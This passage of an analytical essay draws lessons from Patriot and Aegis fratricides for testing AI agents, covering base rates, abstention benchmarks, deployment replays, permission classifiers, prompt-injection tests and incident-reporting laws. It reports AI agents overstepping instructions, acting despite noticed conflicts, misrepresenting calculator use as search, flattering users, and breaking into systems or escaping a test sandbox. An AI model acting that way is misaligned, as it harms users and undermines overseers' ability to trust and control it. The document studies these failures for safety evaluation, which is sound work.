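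The test would have been more useful on the Gettysburg, whose log recorded about 11 failures of Mode 5 IFF a day. Nobody has published the normal rate, but if it was one failure a day, the chance of 11 or more on a given day would have been about 1 in 100 million. A sailor with the log and a rule for when to report failures could have raised the alarm days before the shooting.

### The cost of false alarms

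Researchers often compare detectors at the setting used for the photographs, where 5 percent of ordinary inputs set off the alarm. Over the 41,000 coalition flights in 2003, that would mean

41,000 × 0.05 = 2,050 alerts,

or 68 a day. Even if the detector had also flagged both jets that were shot down, only about 1 alert in 1,000 would have concerned one of them.

The number of alerts each crew gets depends on what counts as a case. According to the Defense Science Board, there were about 60 Patriot batteries, so 2,050 alerts in 30 days is roughly one a day for each. But batteries could see the same aircraft many times. If each sighting counts as a case, a 5 percent alert rate would produce 50,000 alerts for every million sightings, or 28 a day for each battery over the same 30 days. A crew that finds nothing behind hundreds of alerts will probably stop checking them closely.

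It would be cheaper to run the check only when Patriot is about to fire. The false alarms would then fall on real missiles. With nine of them, the chance of wrongly questioning at least one is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the question takes to answer, and a ballistic missile leaves very little time. The check would also have passed the Tornado.

### Whether agents stop when something is wrong

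A language model also computes probabilities, but for the next piece of text, and an unlikely word does not necessarily indicate an unfamiliar situation. Much of the recent research on agents therefore examines behavior, testing whether an agent stops or asks when its instructions conflict with its surroundings.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is sound and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a file dated 2024 that an official register lists as 2025. An agent scores only if it completes the sound version and declines or questions the changed one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, at 28 percent on average.

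The scores also show a trade-off like the one between missed threats and false alarms. Gemini 3 Flash completed 92 percent of the sound tasks but held back on only 44 percent of the unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 77 percent of the sound tasks and held back on 79 percent of the unsound ones.

Agents often failed even though they had noticed the problem. In 74 percent of the failures where the warning appeared only during the work, agents had already received it and went ahead anyway. Some canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. *ClashBench* (2026) tested agents that needed a resource another task was already using. The agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 65 percent of runs, yet often disrupted the other task without asking.

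*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of older agents. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. These figures probably exaggerate how often agents ignore evidence, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent used the evidence and recovered. Another limitation is that an AI model annotated the runs.

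Agents often don't tell users when their information conflicts. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave openly available models a stored user preference that contradicted a written procedure. In 1,383 runs, the models stopped to ask 5.9 percent of the time and disclosed nothing in 89 percent. The format partly explains this, since the models almost never wrote text alongside a tool call. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, found that agents mentioned conflicting answers most in the first tenth of a run, and that several then failed to follow up or to admit the remaining doubt at the end. Telling agents to be more open about uncertainty often helped, but it also tended to lower accuracy.

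Newer models do much better when there is something to notice. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as canceling a named passenger's reservation when two reservations fit the name. They varied only what the search tool returned. They tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra).

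| What the search returned | Share of runs in which earlier agents acted | Share of runs in which the newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no hint of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the count showed a second record, the newest models always opened it and never acted on a guess. They also never acted when a user said a folder was empty but the tool showed a file in it. Without a hint, though, they canceled almost as readily as if there were only one reservation. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Before an agent asks the user anything, its chance of acting can differ between the two situations by at most D, the distance between what it sees in each. If the search results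 are identical, D is zero and the agent is equally likely to act in both situations, which puts it in the same position as a detector looking at the Tornado.

An agent could still ask every time. Instructing the earlier agents to act only on what the user's words authorized cut their rate from 54 to 9 percent when the tool showed a count. The instruction also made them less willing to act when there was only one record. When the tool hid any second record, the instruction reduced action about equally whether or not there was one. Like a lower alarm threshold, it made the agents more cautious without giving them any new information.

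Changing the tool worked better. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code. When the search tool returned that customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then made the tool withhold every account until the user gave a matching street address. Wrong changes fell to zero, and the earlier agents completed 66.5 percent of tasks, compared with 66 percent when there was no second customer. The fix works only if the user knows the address and is honest about it, and if the designers anticipated that two customers might share a name.

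## Which lessons carry over to evaluating AI agents?

Detectors catch only some unfamiliar conditions, so developers still have to learn most of what they know about an agent by testing it before release. The military record suggests six testing practices, most of which AI developers already follow in some form.

### Use the base rate of real use

Patriot entered the 2003 war after tests with few friendly aircraft, then met more than 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile it engaged. An agent can look too good in testing for the same reason. Suppose a bank has an agent that suspends fraudulent accounts. It catches 99 percent of fraud and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of honest accounts. If a share f of all accounts is fraudulent, then

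precision = 0.99 · f / (0.99 · f + 0.005 · (1 − f)).

For a million accounts, the results are as follows.

| Share of accounts that are fraudulent | Fraudulent accounts suspended | Honest accounts suspended | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 4,950 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 5,000 | 2% |

In the last row, the agent suspends about 50 honest customers for every fraudster, although its two error rates are the same as in the first row.

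The bank can measure the two error rates separately and put the real share of fraud into the formula, so it doesn't need a test set in which only 1 account in 10,000 is fraudulent. Such a set would contain hardly any fraud. But the bank does need many honest accounts. To reach even 50 percent precision in the last row, the agent could wrongly flag only about 1 honest account in 10,000. By the sample-size rule used for Patriot, confirming that would take about 30,000 honest accounts without a mistake. They would have to be typical customers, because obviously honest accounts would make the agent look more accurate than it is.

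*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to test chat models on real use. OpenAI took about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior. When the rate of a misbehavior in real use later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the replays were right 92 percent of the time, while the difficult prompts were right 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

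The replays were less impressive when compared with a simpler method, which assumes that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than this method in only 11 of 20 categories, and they were not more accurate on average. Their worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

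Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to unrealistic tools and other differences between the replay and the real product. Changes in what users asked had a much smaller effect, causing errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. A tester with a perfect sample of real requests can therefore still get a wrong answer if the test environment doesn't match the real product.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and simulating deployment can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations. When OpenAI used 100,000 public conversations instead of private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

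### Write down the tested conditions

Before the 1991 Scud attack on Dhahran, nobody told Patriot crews how many hours their computer could safely run. A written limit might have prompted someone to restart it.

For an agent, a useful record would give the longest run that testers tried, the tools they connected, and how many tasks were impossible. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires less. By the time they release a new frontier model, developers must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's law requires identical reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But intended uses can be broader than what was tested, since a developer can intend an agent for all office work after testing it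 on a few hundred tasks. For military AI, ARI proposes that contractors also document representative training data and known failure modes before they win a contract.

Writing down the operating conditions is itself difficult. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, recommend working out during design how a person and an AI system could mislead each other. They acknowledge that how to check whether stated operating conditions are correct is still an open research question. Even a simple condition can be false. For example, the prompts in Anthropic's hacking exercises stated that the models had no internet access, but nobody had made sure of it.

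### Test the agent with its reviewers

The Army counted on Patriot crews to catch wrong labels but never tested whether they would. Anthropic has run nearly that test on people supervising Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) blocked it. A classifier, a separate AI check that approves or blocks the agent's actions, stopped 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

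The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits Hawley's doubt that anyone can stay reliable through a long, dull watch.

Combining the testers with the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. People and software evidently tended to miss the same commands.

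The study probably understates how well engineers review actions that affect their own work, because its testers had nothing to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask gets more done. In real use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes before starting work. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. People may pay more attention to one substantial decision than to many small ones, though a user can reject a plan without noticing any danger in it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a similar pattern, in which experienced users check fewer individual steps but interrupt more often.

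Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose the mode themselves and may keep riskier work under manual control.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives worse figures for an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), only about 2 percent of its blocks would be justified, as with the fraud agent. But wrong blocks do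 much less harm here, because a blocked coding agent usually finds another way to do the job, while a wrongly suspended customer can't get at their money.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. This addresses a problem from the Tornado case, where the crew's check relied on evidence the computer had already used. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, which will help only if they check them more carefully than the testers did.

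### Make the signals fail on purpose

When friendly jets' IFF replies went missing, the Gettysburg's crew took the silence as a sign of missiles. If testers had secretly suppressed some replies during an exercise, they would have seen how the crew reacted. Agents depend on similar signals, such as names, account records and statements about who owns a server. In one example Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

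Zhao and colleagues ran this kind of test with their search tool, and the newest models usually held back only if the tool's output hinted at a second match. Anthropic ran one by editing the evidence in replays of its hacking incidents.

Prompt injection is a hostile version of the same problem. An attacker plants instructions in a web page or file, and the agent mistakes them for its user's. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, tried 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode, which OpenAI has since updated. Ten attempts at one attack are not independent, so the sample-size rule should be applied to the 72 attacks. With no successes among them, the rule excludes only success rates above about 4 percent, whereas 720 independent attempts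 would exclude rates above about 0.4 percent.

Signals can also fail without an attacker, as they did on the Gettysburg. An injection test doesn't cover a record that arrives late or is a day out of date. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) proposes requiring military AI to pass trials with degraded sensors, stale data and deliberate deception before it leaves controlled testing.

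### Follow known defects to the release decision

In 2006 the Army sought to release new Patriot software despite fratricides in testing, on the promise of later fixes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar decision in April 2025. Some expert testers thought an update to GPT-4o "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. No release test measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. OpenAI launched the update, found it noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it within days. It later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to let such problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

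Anthropic tracked a defect more carefully before making its classifier the default. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, gave it examples of attacks that the classifier had missed. Anthropic changed the classifier, and Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, and Anthropic published the remaining rate. The attacks were artificial and designed to be difficult, so 7 percent is not a forecast for ordinary use. But the people deciding on release had an independent measurement of the defect after the repair.

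California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before a release, but the developer sets its own thresholds. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

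### Retest after every change

Patriot's clock error became dangerous only when the Army used the same computer against faster targets and left it running at a fixed site. Companies change their agents far more often, and changing a single sentence in an agent's instructions can be enough to make it worse.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three harmful changes in March and April 2026. The company first reduced how much the agent reasoned by default, to make it faster. It then introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. Finally, it told the agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers under 100 words. Weeks of internal testing found no harm from these limits, but when the company later ran a broader set of tests, performance on one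 test dropped by 3 percent.

Like the fault at Dhahran, the idle-session bug appeared only after a length of time that ordinary tests didn't include. It got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff were using different versions from the public. Users had noticed a decline in quality, and one of them, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 session files. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version, run broad tests on each model whenever the standing instructions change, and release risky changes gradually. It has not yet published evidence on how well these measures work.

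Retesting only when a new model comes out may not be enough. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

### Accident inquiries and incident reports

All six practices depend on developers learning from failures, including those at other companies. Military inquiries have been slow and sometimes secretive, but several produced detailed public accounts. California's reporting rules and New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require much faster reporting but much less information.

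| | Gettysburg inquiry | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report | The Navy | The developer | The developer |
| Timing | Public almost a year after the accident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours |
| Required contents | Not fixed; the report ran to 152 pages | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items |
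| What the public sees | The report, with names and many conclusions blacked out | An anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | An anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |

Both states require a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both also exempt incident reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), California can share the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed.

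California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, as death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), or a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly raises such a risk. The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 apparently meet none of these conditions, since Anthropic reported no injuries and found no attempt at concealment. KQED describes another case from 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. That would not qualify either if nobody was hurt or deceived. The public knows about these incidents because the companies chose to disclose them.

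Near misses are often the most useful incidents to share. Before the 2003 shootdowns, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but the units in Kuwait never heard about them. An anonymized annual summary would probably have reached them too late. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more frankly, and California's legislature argued that published details could endanger the public. But the state could send other developers a technical warning without naming the company.

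The American military also withholds information, including its full reports on the 2003 shootdowns. The main advantage of its inquiries was that people other than the crew could question witnesses and examine recordings. California's law requires officials to review a developer's report but does not provide for such an investigation.

### Fixed rules and trained models

ARI argues that the accidents with Aegis and Patriot happened within software whose logic was "retrospectively legible", and that trained systems don't work this way. If so, the older systems may offer few lessons for testing agents. An engineer who finds that Patriot's missile criteria are too broad can narrow them and work out which tracks the change will affect. Anthropic could not find a single cause of its models' break-ins, even in its own training records. Repairs to trained systems are also less predictable. OpenAI's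 early assessment was that several changes to GPT-4o, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make it sycophantic.

But readable code did not make the older accidents easy to explain. The Tornado's silent transponder and the missile label on the F/A-18 both remain partly unexplained. The main uncertainties concerned people, radio signals and missing recordings, and source code could not have resolved them. Nobody could rerun a Patriot crew's decisions, but Anthropic could replay its models' runs, change one sentence and count how often the outcome changed. These tests show what affects a model's behavior but don't fully explain why.

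ARI's distinction therefore matters most for repairing systems and for predicting errors in untested conditions. It matters much less for the six practices, because the precision formula depends only on error rates, however the software produces them, and a known defect can get lost between testers and managers in any organization.

Defense systems can also repeat an error across units, so AI models differ from them mainly in scale. Another objection, made in Small Wars Journal, is that the 2003 failure involved a single battery's identification system, while a faulty AI model would repeat its error everywhere it runs. This overstates the contrast, because two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile before the F/A-18 shootdown, and the Gettysburg's IFF problem existed across the fleet. At 1 failure in 23,500 runs, the rough rate in Anthropic's first search, a million runs a day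 would produce about 43 failures daily. Having a second copy of the same model check the first may not help much, because it can share the fault. But a developer can repair every copy almost at once. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in about a day, while Patriot's corrected clock software took ten days to reach Dhahran.

Open-ended tasks are a more serious limit on the analogy. Patriot sorts objects in the sky into a few types, but an agent may do accounting in the morning and repair a database in the afternoon. Nobody can list all the conditions it will face, and a new use has no past traffic for estimating a base rate. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems includes one partial answer, which is to certify a system for particular tasks. A company could do the same with an agent, but the agent would lose some of the flexibility that made it attractive.

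Agents are much easier to retest, however. Showing that a new version of Patriot was no worse than in 2003 would take about 61,500 clean passes by friendly aircraft. OpenAI used 120,000 recorded runs by its employees' coding agents to simulate the use of a newer model, with another AI model imitating the tools. OpenAI gave the imitating model the relevant code and a database of earlier tool responses. A model asked to distinguish simulated runs from real ones then did hardly better than chance. Replaying real use may also reduce evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of simulated chats as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real chats and almost all of the traditional tests.

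Even so, a replay starts from a past event, and a simulated tool may omit the fault that matters, as Patriot's simulators omitted IFF.

| Lesson from air defense | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test at the real base rate | Yes | The formula is the same, and developers can sample real use |
| Write down the tested conditions | In part | No list can cover open-ended tasks |
| Test the system with its reviewers | Yes | Testers can plant errors and count how many people catch |
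| Make signals fail on purpose | In part | Software makes it cheap, but testers must think of the failure |
| Follow defects to the release decision | Yes | The weakness is in the organization, not the technology |
| Retest after a change | Yes, more often | Small changes can affect every user within hours |
| Ask a second unit to confirm | In part | It helps only if the second unit has different weaknesses or evidence |
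| Find the faulty rule and correct it | No | A trained model usually has no single rule to correct |
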